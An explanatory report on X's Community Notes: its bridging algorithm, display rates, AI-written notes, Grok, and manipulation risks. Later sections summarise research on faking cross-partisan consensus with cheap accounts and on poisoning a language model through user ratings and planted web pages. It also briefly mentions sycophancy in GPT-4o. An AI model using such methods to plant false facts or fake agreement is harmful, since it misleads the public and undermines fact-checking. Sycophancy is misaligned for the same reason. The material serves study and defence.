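Community Notes is X's crowd fact-checking programme, which began as a pilot in January 2021. Volunteers, called contributors, propose short comments on other people's posts. Other contributors rate those comments, so the people who write a correction don't decide whether the public sees it. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind both X and Grok.

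A note that X displays has passed an independent review, and anyone who sees the post can read it. Someone who argues with Grok or clicks a thumbs-down gets neither an independent review nor a public note. Writing a note, like filing an appeal, starts a set procedure, but most notes never reach a decision.

### From proposal to display

1. A contributor writes a note, usually with links, and classifies the post as "potentially misleading" or "not misleading". New contributors first have to earn this ability by rating other people's notes.
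2. Other contributors rate the note "helpful" (which counts as 1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). They can also tick reasons, such as good sources or biased language.
3. An algorithm turns the ratings into a score.
4. At 0.40 or above, X displays the note under the post. At −0.08 or below, it labels the note unhelpful. Anything in between "needs more ratings", and only contributors can see it.

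In practice a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it, Miller and colleagues report.

X doesn't simply average the ratings, because the larger political side could then push through whatever it liked. It uses a *bridging algorithm*, a scoring rule that rewards approval from people who usually disagree with each other. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the pilot, describes how the algorithm predicts each rating:

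predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note intercept + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean is how readily contributors in general call notes helpful, and leniency is how far one rater departs from that mean. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a single scale, and their product raises the prediction when they are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The *note intercept* is the part of the score that remains after accounting for shared viewpoint, and X compares it with 0.40.

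The software adjusts all these numbers until its predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, which places people who rate notes alike near each other on the scale. It uses no data on who is left-wing or right-wing. On X, the scale still closely follows politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

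Take an overall mean of 0.17 and two groups of raters with average leniency, one at −0.5 and the other at +0.5:

- The group at +0.5 rates the first note 1 and the group at −0.5 rates it 0. A note intercept of 0.33 and a note viewpoint of 1 fit this exactly, because 0.17 + 0.33 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.17 + 0.33 − 0.5 = 0. The intercept is below 0.40, so the note stays hidden.
- The group at +0.5 rates the second note 1 and the group at −0.5 rates it 0.8. The intercept is now 0.73 and the note viewpoint only 0.2, so X displays the note.

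More supporters on one side would not raise the first note's intercept. If 90 people at +0.5 rated the note 1 and ten at −0.5 rated it 0, its intercept would still be 0.33, even though its average rating would be 0.9, the same as the second note's average when the second note's two groups are equal in size.

### A note that only one side has rated

If nobody at −0.5 has rated a note yet, the formula alone can't show whether the note is good or merely partisan. If everyone at +0.5 has rated it 1, the intercept plus half the note's viewpoint must equal 0.83. An intercept of 0.83 with a viewpoint of 0 fits, and so does an intercept of 0.33 with a viewpoint of 1.

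The algorithm chooses between them using *regularisation*, which adds a penalty for large numbers that is heavier for intercepts than for viewpoints. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the weights as 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for viewpoints, each multiplied by the square of the number. The penalty is about 0.103 for the first solution and about 0.046 for the second. The solution that fits with the lowest penalty has an intercept of 0.37 and a viewpoint of 0.92, so the algorithm treats the praise mostly as partisanship and the note stays hidden.

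The note fails only narrowly, though. If the raters were at +0.4 instead of +0.5, the same calculation would give an intercept of 0.46, and the note would pass. The American think tank R Street explains in *AI Writers on Community Notes* that X has a separate filter that holds back notes whose support comes mostly from one side.

Regularisation also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. Li and Bakker point out that the penalty stays the same size however many people rate a note, while the ratings' influence grows with their number. A good note that arrives late, when fewer people are looking at the post, can therefore score lower than it would have earlier.

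*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) notes that X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can recompute its decisions. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) did so. A contributor who thinks X has wrongly hidden a note can check the calculation, but nobody can do this for Grok's decisions on Grokipedia.

### How much X displays, and how late

According to Wack and Warren, contributors had written 3,133,544 notes by 1 October 2026, and 267,538 of them (8.5%) had the "helpful" status that puts a note on display. The share is low partly because X never displays notes that call a post "not misleading", however well people rate them. Such notes make up 19.6% of the total, and without them the share on display is about 10.6%.

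A bigger reason is that most notes never get a verdict. In R Street's data, which run from September 2025 to March 2026, 79.5% of the notes that people wrote still needed more ratings. Of those that got a verdict, 68.5% were judged helpful. More raters would help only up to a point. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so nearly half remained undecided despite having ten or more.

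When a note receives a verdict, the verdict comes a median of about six hours after the note is written, and one in ten takes roughly 45 hours or longer, according to R Street. Readers wait longer because somebody has to write the note first. In the spring of 2025, Bobek and colleagues found a median of 21 hours between a post and its first helpful note, among posts that people had asked Grok about.

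Human participation has weakened. Indicator (2025) reported that contributors wrote 26% fewer notes in the first ten months of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, and that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4%. Japan was an exception, where the number of contributors rose by 8%. R Street's later figures look more like a plateau, with people writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month.

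Grok may be one cause of the decline. According to Indicator, Zhou and Hou projected a trend from the three months before Grok's launch on X. They found that the numbers of notes, ratings, contributors and requests for notes all fell below that trend in the three months after the launch. Three months is a short baseline for a programme that was already shrinking. Renault and colleagues also saw fewer notes after the launch, but said their data did not show that Grok was the reason.

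Notes that do appear clearly reduce the spread of misleading posts. Among the studies Miller and colleagues cite, one by Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts dropped by 46% once a note was attached. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted a note written for the specific post more than a generic misinformation label.

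Few posts get these benefits. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NewsGuard found notes on only 13 of the posts it had identified as spreading false election claims. That left 93.1% of the claims unflagged, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). In Wack and Warren's sample of posts that people had asked Grok to check, 3.3% had a displayed note. Popular posts were more likely to have one, but the posts with notes still had only 5.3% of the likes.

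### Notes written by AI

In the autumn of 2025, soon after X began admitting AI writers, eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day, according to the Tow Center's analysis in Columbia Journalism Review. AI's share was about 18% in early January 2026, and in the first three weeks of May eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, Indicator found. In June, X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% by itself.

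Miller and colleagues report that the total number of notes X displayed each day also grew, and by September 2026 was 86% higher than a year earlier. They found that 42% of the posts with a displayed note in June had no note proposed by a human, so much of what AI writes seems to cover posts that would otherwise have gone without a note. A few of those posts might have got a human note if the AI had been slower.

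An outside developer can also run an AI writer once it passes some tests. For example, at least 95% of the links in its trial notes must work, and a model checks whether the notes address the claim and avoid giving opinions. The number of notes it can write each day then depends on its *hit rate*, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

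Two studies compared AI notes with human ones and seem to contradict each other:

| Study | AI notes that X displayed | Human notes that X displayed |
|---|---|---|
| R Street, all notes over seven months | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

R Street counted 31,464 AI notes from 24 accounts. Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built one AI writer and ran it on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts.

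The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. On the posts in Li and Bakker's sample, human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, about twice the human average and the same as R Street's figure for AI. R Street's human total also includes notes that call a post "not misleading", which AI writers can't submit and X can't display. Without these notes, the human rate is about 11%.

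Li and Bakker's comparison has the opposite bias. At the time, their AI writer received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to come later and got a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then had a small but real advantage, averaging 0.21 against 0.18 for the human notes. Slightly more of the AI notes would have reached 0.40 (2.4% against 1.9%), but that difference could be due to chance.

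Raters across the political scale liked the AI notes at least slightly better, with the biggest gain near the centre and the smallest on the right. They more often praised the sources and less often complained of bias. But raters who objected to an AI note were more likely to say that the post didn't need one (36.6% against 25.7%). The AI writer sometimes corrected jokes, satire or plain opinions. R Street found the same weakness across all AI writers. One bot, for example, fact-checked a viral clip that was obviously entertainment.

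X is also testing *collaborative notes*, which can generate several notes for one post. Miller and colleagues excluded this pilot from their measurements, so their figures don't show whether it works better than a single AI draft.

### Training a writer on people's ratings

Besides selecting finished notes, the ratings can help train a model to write them. In 2025 Li and colleagues argued for letting AI write notes while people's ratings decide which ones X displays, and Miller and colleagues follow that principle. Their main writing model is a version of Grok with extra training on what raters previously found helpful.

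One way to do this is to train a second model on past notes, and whether they were displayed, to predict whether a new note would be. That prediction can then be used as the reward in reinforcement learning. X has such a predictor, but Miller and colleagues describe using it to filter finished drafts. Another model tracks the real ratings as they come in and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

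This is a better signal than the thumbs-up ratings that helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 people wrongly think the Boston video is old. If those 60 are all on one political side and the other 40 are all on the opposite side, a reward for raw approval favours the false answer. Under the bridging formula, ignoring regularisation, a note that says "old" and a note that says "new" both get 0.33, so the model gets no extra reward for either siding with the larger group or telling the truth.

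A model trained this way learns to write notes that raters will accept, which may include notes that only look well sourced. X's own AI writer therefore compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the pages a note links to. If a note says that a video is old, a source must show the same video. The AI note about the "No Kings" footage should have failed this check, because none of its three links showed that footage. But other AI writers don't have to use the check.

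### Grok answers first

Community Notes and Grok mostly deal with different posts. Bobek and colleagues searched the Community Notes data for 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about in the spring of 2025. Someone had requested a note on 11.2% of them, but only 4.9% had received one, whether or not it was displayed. Among posts that people wanted verified, 10.0% had received a note, but only 2.2% had a helpful one.

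In 85.7% of cases where a post had both a Grok reply and a crowd note, people had called on Grok before the note was visible. Grok replied in a median of 2.7 minutes, while the first helpful note took 21 hours. By early 2026 the gap had narrowed because notes appeared sooner. Wack and Warren found that Grok answered in 59 seconds and that the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

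In Bobek and colleagues' data, the number of questions to Grok about a post did not predict whether it would get a helpful note. Contributors may not have noticed the questions, since most are in reply threads. X has since begun to treat "@grok is this true?" under a post as a weak sign that the post may need a note, and can add the post to the largest of the lists that AI writers work from. That list has about 24,000 posts a day, and the Community Writer discards most of them before drafting a note, so one question adds little to a post's chance of getting one.

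A displayed note can also change Grok's answers. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, users kept asking Grok about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Before the post had a note, Grok accepted the video as showing damage at Tel Aviv's airport in 31% of its answers. After a note appeared, Grok began to cite it and its answers improved, according to DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). For anyone disputing Grok's answer about a post, getting a note onto that post may be the most practical way to correct the answer for later users.

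Grok also influences the notes. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human notes cited Grok's posts or pages, and X's AI writer is built on Grok. A reader who sees Grok and a note agree may therefore be seeing the same system's output twice, as probably happened with the Boston video. The raters are the independent part of the process, provided that they check the sources themselves instead of asking Grok.

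### Using a note against an AI's answer

Grok's public answers are posts on X, and contributors can propose a note on any post. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often Grok's own replies carry one. The closest evidence is about replies in general. Wack and Warren found that only one of 5,384 replies that people had asked Grok to check had a displayed note. If the rate is similar for Grok's answers, roughly one in several thousand has a note.

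The size of the audience makes that plausible. The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views. For X to display a note there, about ten of those 44 people would have to be contributors who rated it, and they would need to come from both sides. An answer that goes viral could meet both conditions, but most answers can't. Mantzarlis (2026) observed in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that even X's head of product has resorted to correcting Grok in public posts.

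A note on the original post gets more readers, but it works only when Grok has endorsed a false post, which a contributor can flag as misleading. If Grok rejects a true post, a contributor can write a note saying that the post is accurate, but X's rules keep such notes hidden. Contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample. Raters marked these notes helpful more often than the notes that flagged posts as misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%), but X displayed none of them. Someone defending the Boston footage could have got a note displayed under the posts that accused MSNBC, but not under MSNBC's clip.

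X has said it plans to let these notes qualify. Wack and Warren traced the restriction to a single setting in the scoring code, so the technical change looks small. The change would matter for disputes with an AI, because among questioned posts that got a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% to be true.

Crowd notes are much harder to apply to private chats with an assistant. Everyone who opens a post on X sees the same text, so many people can rate the same note about it. An assistant writes a new answer for each person, and usually nobody else sees that answer or can rate a note on it. A note on one answer also might not fit the next, which could word the claim differently or leave it out. Many people also wouldn't want strangers reading their conversations.

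There aren't enough raters to review AI answers one at a time. People asked Grok for a check about 240,000 times a month in early 2026, counting only requests that used one of four stock phrases. Ten ratings for each answer would come to 2.4 million a month, about half of all the ratings contributors were giving to notes at the time. Answers to other requests, and from other bots, would need ratings too.

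A company could instead attach notes to claims. Users would flag a claim such as "this video dates from 2017" without sharing the rest of the chat, and software would group flags about the same claim. Contributors would then rate one note on it, and the assistant would show that note whenever it was about to repeat the claim. The weak point is matching notes to answers. A note about the 2025 Boston rally must not appear under an answer about the 2017 one, and an assistant that has misidentified the video will search for the wrong note.

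### What agreement shows about truth

Notes that win agreement tend to be accurate, at least where researchers have looked. According to Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. *Community Notes* (2025) limits this claim to some domains. Raters can consult well-established sources on health, but they often have none for a breaking news story.

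Raters also seem to distinguish good corrections from bad ones. In Wack and Warren's data, X displayed a note on 27.5% of the contributor-flagged posts that Grok classified as false, but on only 15.5% of those it classified as true. The comparison is imperfect, because Grok's classifications can be wrong and some of the notes on "true" posts objected to missing context.

Agreement across viewpoints is good evidence when the two sides would make different mistakes. If a Democrat and a Republican both accept a correction about a Democratic senator, party loyalty probably hasn't misled them both. But they may well share other errors, such as a popular misconception or trust in the same wrong news report.

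The formula can't detect a mistake that both sides share. Suppose that 60% of each side thinks the Boston video is old. Each side gives the false note an average rating of 0.6, which results in an intercept of 0.43, so X displays it. The true note's intercept is 0.23. When opinion doesn't divide along the viewpoint scale, the algorithm works like a vote in which a note needs an average rating of 0.57 to be displayed.

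That can happen without any misconception, because the scale has only one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) says X limits it to one to avoid reading patterns into noise and expects to add more as its data grow. Until then, the software may not detect a quarrel between fans of two football clubs, who are spread across left and right, so the larger club's fans could outvote the smaller's.

A true note can also stay hidden because one side won't accept it. In R Street's data, X displayed 5.7% of human-written notes about politics, compared with 11.2% of those about celebrities and entertainment. Some of the political notes were surely poor, but the public can't tell whether a hidden note was wrong, unpopular with one side or unread. Readers may take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is true. In an experiment that Wack and Warren cite, labels on some false headlines made people more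 inclined to believe the headlines without labels.

Contributors have reason to avoid such subjects. They gain standing when their notes earn "helpful" status and lose it when their notes are judged unhelpful. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) points out that these scores therefore shape which contributors influence public debate. Contributors who add unwelcome but well-documented facts may do worse under these rules than those who write only what both sides already accept.

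One dated recording from another camera could settle a dispute about when a video was filmed. But the bridging formula has no term for evidence, so a note that links to that recording does better only if raters open the link. The formula gives their ratings the same weight as those from people who didn't open it.

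## Coordinated manipulation and what it costs

The bridging formula does not check whether ten accounts belong to ten people, so someone who controls all ten can influence which notes X displays. Other ways of disputing an AI's answer have similar weaknesses.

An attacker may have one of three aims, which would have looked like this in the dispute over the Boston video:

- *Getting a false correction accepted* would have put a note on display that dated the footage to 2017.
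- *Blocking a true correction* would have meant voting down the note that linked to same-day video.
- *Flooding the channel* would have meant sending so many complaints that reviewers rarely reached the genuine ones.

A defence against one kind of manipulation can make another easier. If X raised the score a note needs to be shown, attackers would find it harder to get a false note published but easier to keep a true one hidden.

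Flooding a review team with bogus complaints takes the least skill. Suppose a team can decide 1,000 complaints a day and receives 200 genuine ones. If someone adds 9,800 bogus complaints and the team picks at random, it will reach only about 20 of the genuine ones. But a high volume doesn't prove bad intent. Many of the requests from Grokipedia's busiest users may have been useful.

### Faking agreement between opponents

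Bridging resists ordinary vote-stuffing, because extra supporters on one side add little to a note's score. But the algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint only from their past ratings. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) showed that coordinated accounts could build rating histories that make them look like political opponents, then all praise the same note. The result is *synthetic consensus*, a false appearance of agreement across viewpoints.

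Selvam and colleagues tested this in a simulation, using ratings that X had published up to January 2025. A hundred fake accounts each rated 100 existing notes, and the algorithm placed the accounts at viewpoints from about −0.4 to +0.4, on both sides of the political divide. The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to pass 0.40, the score at which X displays it. The table gives the share of notes that would need fewer than ten extra ratings.

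| Note's score before the attack | Fake accounts between −0.4 and +0.4 | Fake accounts between −1 and +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all notes under the line) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's main estimate is that attackers could raise up to 10.7% of below-median notes above the threshold. That figure assumes fake accounts with more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts reached, so 7.0% is the better estimate for this attack. No note that raters had clearly rejected was this easy to raise above the threshold. The figures don't show how many of the vulnerable notes were false, since an accurate note can also have a low score.

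The analysis also exposed a flaw that occasionally lets a "not helpful" rating raise a note's score. For each note, the algorithm in effect fits a straight line through the raters' viewpoints and their ratings, and the note intercept is the height of that line at the centre of the scale. If everyone who has rated the note is near −0.5 and likes it, a "not helpful" rating from someone at −1 lowers that end of the line and tilts it so that it rises at the centre.

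Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost of manipulating one note as:

cost = training a model + (ratings needed × accounts per rating × cost of an account) + (ratings needed × cost of casting a rating)

Training a model to predict how notes will score costs almost nothing. Each account costs about $3 a month for a cheap phone plan, because X requires a verified phone number. Each rating takes about $0.05 worth of somebody's time. Ten ratings from ten separate accounts would therefore cost about $30.50 (10 × $3 + 10 × $0.05).

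If X counted only ratings from a random 1% of contributors, chosen separately for each note, an attacker would need about 100 accounts for every rating that counted. The cost would rise to 10 × 100 × $3 + $0.50, or about $3,000.

Both totals are rough. Accounts must be at least six months old before they can rate, and an attacker who paid for the phone numbers for those six months would spend about $180 without sampling and $18,000 with it. But the attacker can use the same accounts against many notes. Using a thousand accounts against 100 notes in one month would bring the cost back down to $30 per note, so random sampling works best if X can also spot accounts that repeatedly appear together.

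### What X's defences give up

Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was an intern there. They disclose these ties, which allowed X to deploy a fix before they published but also give them an interest in presenting the product as well defended. Outsiders can check the attack figures using X's published code and ratings, but those figures cover only the core formula and don't show how much protection the other defences add.

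X uses several defences besides the formula. Most of the drawbacks in this table are inferences from how each one works.

| Defence | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Population sample filtering | X recalculates the score using only ratings it asked contributors for, and holds the note back if the result differs too much | A good note can stay hidden if the people X asked are unrepresentative |
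| Correlated rater detection | X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can discard their ratings | Honest people with the same interests may look coordinated |
| Check on the busiest raters | X recalculates without the most active 0.1% of raters, and notes that then score too low need more ratings | The most committed volunteers count for less, and some notes appear later |
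| Minimum support on each side | A note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side | Notes take longer when mostly one side sees the post |
| Stabilisation period | A note that has just passed the threshold collects more ratings before its status is settled | Readers wait longer for a correction |

X added population sample filtering as a defence because of this research. It is milder than the 1% example, because everyone can still rate any note and the solicited ratings serve as a check. The minimum for each side adds little protection against synthetic consensus, since the fake accounts are already on both sides.

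Selvam and colleagues considered other measures with larger drawbacks. Stricter identity checks would exclude some honest contributors, and tests to keep out automated accounts would slow everyone down. X could have the algorithm compare viewpoints along more dimensions, but it might then reward agreement between people who differ only in their taste in humour or writing style. Hiding the data would make an attack harder to plan, but it would also have prevented outside researchers from finding this attack.

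Attackers also have to keep a false note on display. Once X shows a note widely, more contributors see and rate it, and their ratings can lead X to stop showing it.

### Blocking a true correction

The same method can also hide notes. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many displayed notes below the threshold. X gives such notes a little protection by letting a note that qualified at 0.40 stay displayed, in some cases, until its score falls below 0.39.

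Four of the five defences in the table can only delay a note or hold it back. They help against false notes, but not when attackers have voted down a true one. Only correlated rater detection can remove the hostile ratings.

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how many bad raters it would take to suppress helpful notes across the whole system. It uses a simulation of 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with the truly helpful notes chosen in advance. In the baseline, where every rater was honest, the algorithm still hid roughly 30–40% of the helpful notes.

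They then made some raters vote down helpful notes. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, without coordinating, the algorithm hid every helpful note and displayed only unhelpful ones. A coordinated group that targeted only notes leaning one way needed about 20% of raters to suppress all of those notes, and this did not affect notes leaning the other way. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a coordinated group of as little as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the helpful notes it targeted.

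The breakdown is sudden because of how the algorithm filters out unreliable raters. It drops people whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. This works while bad raters are rare, but once there are enough of them, they determine the verdicts and so appear reliable. In the coordinated attacks, most of the raters the filter removed were honest.

Apart from that filter, the simulation Truong and colleagues describe has only the core formula, without any of the defences in the table. Correlated rater detection would probably catch part of a coordinated group, so a real one-sided campaign would need more accounts than the simulation suggests. This detection would help less against people who act independently. The other four defences wouldn't help, because they only hold notes back. Random sampling wouldn't help either, because if 20% of contributors are bad, about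 20% of a random sample will be too.

The simulated attackers also had an unrealistic advantage, because they knew each note's true quality, whereas real ones would have to guess.

X's data from June 2025 contain 1,153,498 raters, so 5–20% of them would be about 58,000 to 231,000 accounts. At $3 each, these would cost roughly $170,000 to $690,000 a month. Many of the raters are probably inactive, so a smaller number of active accounts might be enough. A political movement could also supply real people for free.

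A campaign of that size would leave evidence. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm displayed fell from around 20% to around 1%. X could watch for such a drop, but it would need a reliable way to tell which side a note favours, and the algorithm's own estimates become less accurate during an attack.

### Planting false facts in the AI itself

An attacker can also try to change what the AI learns or reads, without going through any review.

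Some companies train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI has done. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary users could plant a false fact this way. The user gets the model to produce the false statement some of the time and gives those answers a thumbs-up. Later training makes the statement more likely, even when nobody asks for it.

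Researchers trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were malicious. The model chose a false description of an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice tests before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% when the attack was tailored to the question. For a false financial headline, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a company that checked only that score would miss the attack.

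Adding honest ratings did little to reduce the effect of the malicious ones. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share, probably because they all pushed the model the same way while the honest ones concerned other subjects. A company with a huge number of users therefore can't assume that their ratings will cancel out a small campaign.

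But people usually ask an assistant open questions, and the attack was much weaker on these. The models mostly returned to their earlier answers. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were malicious, the false content appeared in only 16% of answers to open questions. With a different training method, Hillel and colleagues got false answers in about 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open questions. Commercial models are also far larger, and companies may filter suspicious ratings. Using ratings only to flag answers for checking would avoid the problem.

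Planted web pages threaten assistants that search before they answer. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

NewsGuard asked specifically about those claims, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of ordinary answers contained propaganda. Chatbots did better in the 2026 trial by NPR and NewsGuard, but the claims in the two tests may have differed in difficulty. Planted pages are likely to have the most influence on answers about obscure claims, where a search finds little else. Reliable reporting on those subjects would reduce that influence.

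Such pages can also corrupt an honest dispute. Someone may challenge a true answer and cite five websites, unaware that they all belong to one network. An assistant that counted the five as independent would make the same mistake as one that gives in because a user repeats a denial five times.

### When a deposit makes a challenge worthwhile

One way to discourage bad challenges is to require a deposit that the challenger loses if the challenge fails. The best evidence on how such deposits work comes from prediction markets, websites where people bet on the outcome of events. Someone has to rule on what happened before the winners get paid, and a wrong ruling gives the money to the wrong people.

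Polymarket's *Resolution* sets out the rules on one of the largest of these sites:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and deposits money, typically $750.
2. Anyone can dispute it within two hours by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. After a first dispute, someone makes a new proposal. If another person disputes that one too, the case goes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA.
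4. The winner gets the deposit back plus half of the loser's, and a disputed case takes four to six days in all.

Few people use this right. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the rate at about 1.5%. These figures could mean that nearly all proposals were right, or that some people who knew a proposal was wrong couldn't afford the $750 to dispute it.

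In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,323 UMA votes on disputes, and 53.9% ended in the verdict "too early". AI fact-checks need a similar verdict for claims about news that is still developing.

If p is the chance that a challenge succeeds, the challenger gains $375 with probability p and loses $750 otherwise. A challenge therefore pays on average when:

p × 375 > (1 − p) × 750

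This is true when p is greater than two-thirds, so a person with nothing else at stake should challenge only with a fairly strong case. The deposit is meant to discourage weaker challenges.

But many challengers have something else at stake. If a favourable ruling is worth V to them, the challenge pays when p is greater than 750 ÷ (1,125 + V). For a gambler who stands to win $10,000, that threshold is about 7%, so the deposit can fail to deter a gambler who is probably wrong, even though it deters a bystander with a 60% chance of being right.

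It also deters poor people who have good cases. Losing $750 is a small setback for someone with $100,000 and a disaster for someone with $1,000. Economists often model this by measuring money on a logarithmic scale, so that halving what a person owns hurts as much as doubling it helps. With savings of W and nothing else at stake, a person should then challenge only if:

p × ln((W + 375) ÷ W) > (1 − p) × ln(W ÷ (W − 750))

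| Savings | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| $700 | Can't pay the deposit |
| $800 | 88% |
| $1,000 | 81% |
| $10,000 | 68% |
| $100,000 | 67% |

Someone with $1,000 and an 80% chance of success would be wise not to challenge, even though they would gain $150 on average. A smaller deposit would exclude fewer such people, but it would also make bad challenges cheaper. In disputes with an AI, a person might have to leave a damaging falsehood in their biography unchallenged, while a company or a campaign could easily afford to challenge true statements.

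### When the voters get it wrong

A deposit is fair only if the reviewers decide correctly. In March 2025, Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Someone proposed "yes" as the answer, although no qualifying agreement existed. The proposal was challenged, but the token holders voted for "yes", and the bet paid out on that answer.

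The people involved disagree about what went wrong. Polymarket called it a "governance attack". CryptoNewz (2025) reported that one of the five largest holders, known as BornTooLate.eth, had voted "yes" with about 1.3 million tokens, but that UMA's supporters said the system had worked as intended. Digital Money Box's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* reported that a Polymarket user called Tenadome blamed negligence, saying the large holders who vote in every dispute had ignored a clarification of the rules because they wanted their rewards and feared a penalty.

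BornTooLate.eth probably didn't buy the tokens just for this bet. They would have cost more than $2 million, while the biggest winner made just over $55,000, according to Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*. The holder had also begun buying them over a year earlier. But voting doesn't use up the tokens, so a holder who gained $55,000 would still come out ahead unless the scandal lowered the tokens' value by nearly 3%.

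Tenadome's explanation is plausible because UMA takes tokens from those who vote incorrectly, and in practice the winning answer counts as correct. Someone who believes the answer is "no" but expects "yes" to win can therefore protect their tokens by voting "yes". If enough people reason this way, a false answer can win without any coordination.

A few large holders make that more likely, because everyone else can guess how the vote will go. *SoK* (2025) reports that the top five UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and that the top 13 had over 65%, enough to pass a decision. Some voters may also have bets on the result. *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* (Miller, 2026) reports that almost 20% of "judges" have financial ties to the outcome. According to *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026), a lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges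 that the whole process is open to manipulation.

Polymarket refused to refund the losers, who had nowhere further to appeal. Liu and colleagues propose adding an independent review, which anyone could request by paying another deposit. If the reviewers found the vote wrong, the people who had voted for the false answer would lose their stake, and some of that money would compensate the victims. The system would also accept a case only if voters had put up more money than an attacker could gain from a false ruling. In simulations based on past disputes, which assumed that checking takes a medium amount of work, rewards of up to about $120 attracted enough voters for 99% of accepted cases.

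*SoK* recommends secret ballots, panels that include only some of the voters, and panels and deposits that grow with each appeal. Larger panels make it more expensive to control the result, but the rising deposits would again favour richer challengers.

Deposits and voting rules cannot settle a dispute over what words mean. In June 2026, a $345 million bet on peace with Iran got stuck because people disagreed about whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Penalising voters for the "wrong" answer makes no sense when the question has no single right one. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their system and recommend clearer wording before betting starts.

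### Limits and reputation instead of money

A company could limit how many challenges each person can make instead of charging for them. That costs an honest person with one complaint nothing, but it is much weaker against flooding. Filing 10,000 bogus challenges would put $7.5 million at risk under Polymarket's deposit. With a limit of five challenges a month for each account, filing them all in one month would take 2,000 accounts, which would cost about $6,000 at Selvam and colleagues' price.

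A strict limit would also stop useful regular contributors. Grokipedia's 13 heaviest users averaged around 3,000 requests each, which would take about 50 years to submit under that limit. X handles this better by letting its AI note writers submit more notes per day as raters find more of their notes helpful.

That allowance is a kind of reputation requirement, which makes an attacker spend time as well as money because every new account has to build up a record before it can do much. But synthetic consensus relies on accounts that already have such a record, and anyone who can behave well for six months can meet the requirement. If reputation depends on agreeing with the majority, the requirement also penalises people who are right when most others are wrong, as happened to the honest raters in Truong and colleagues' simulation.

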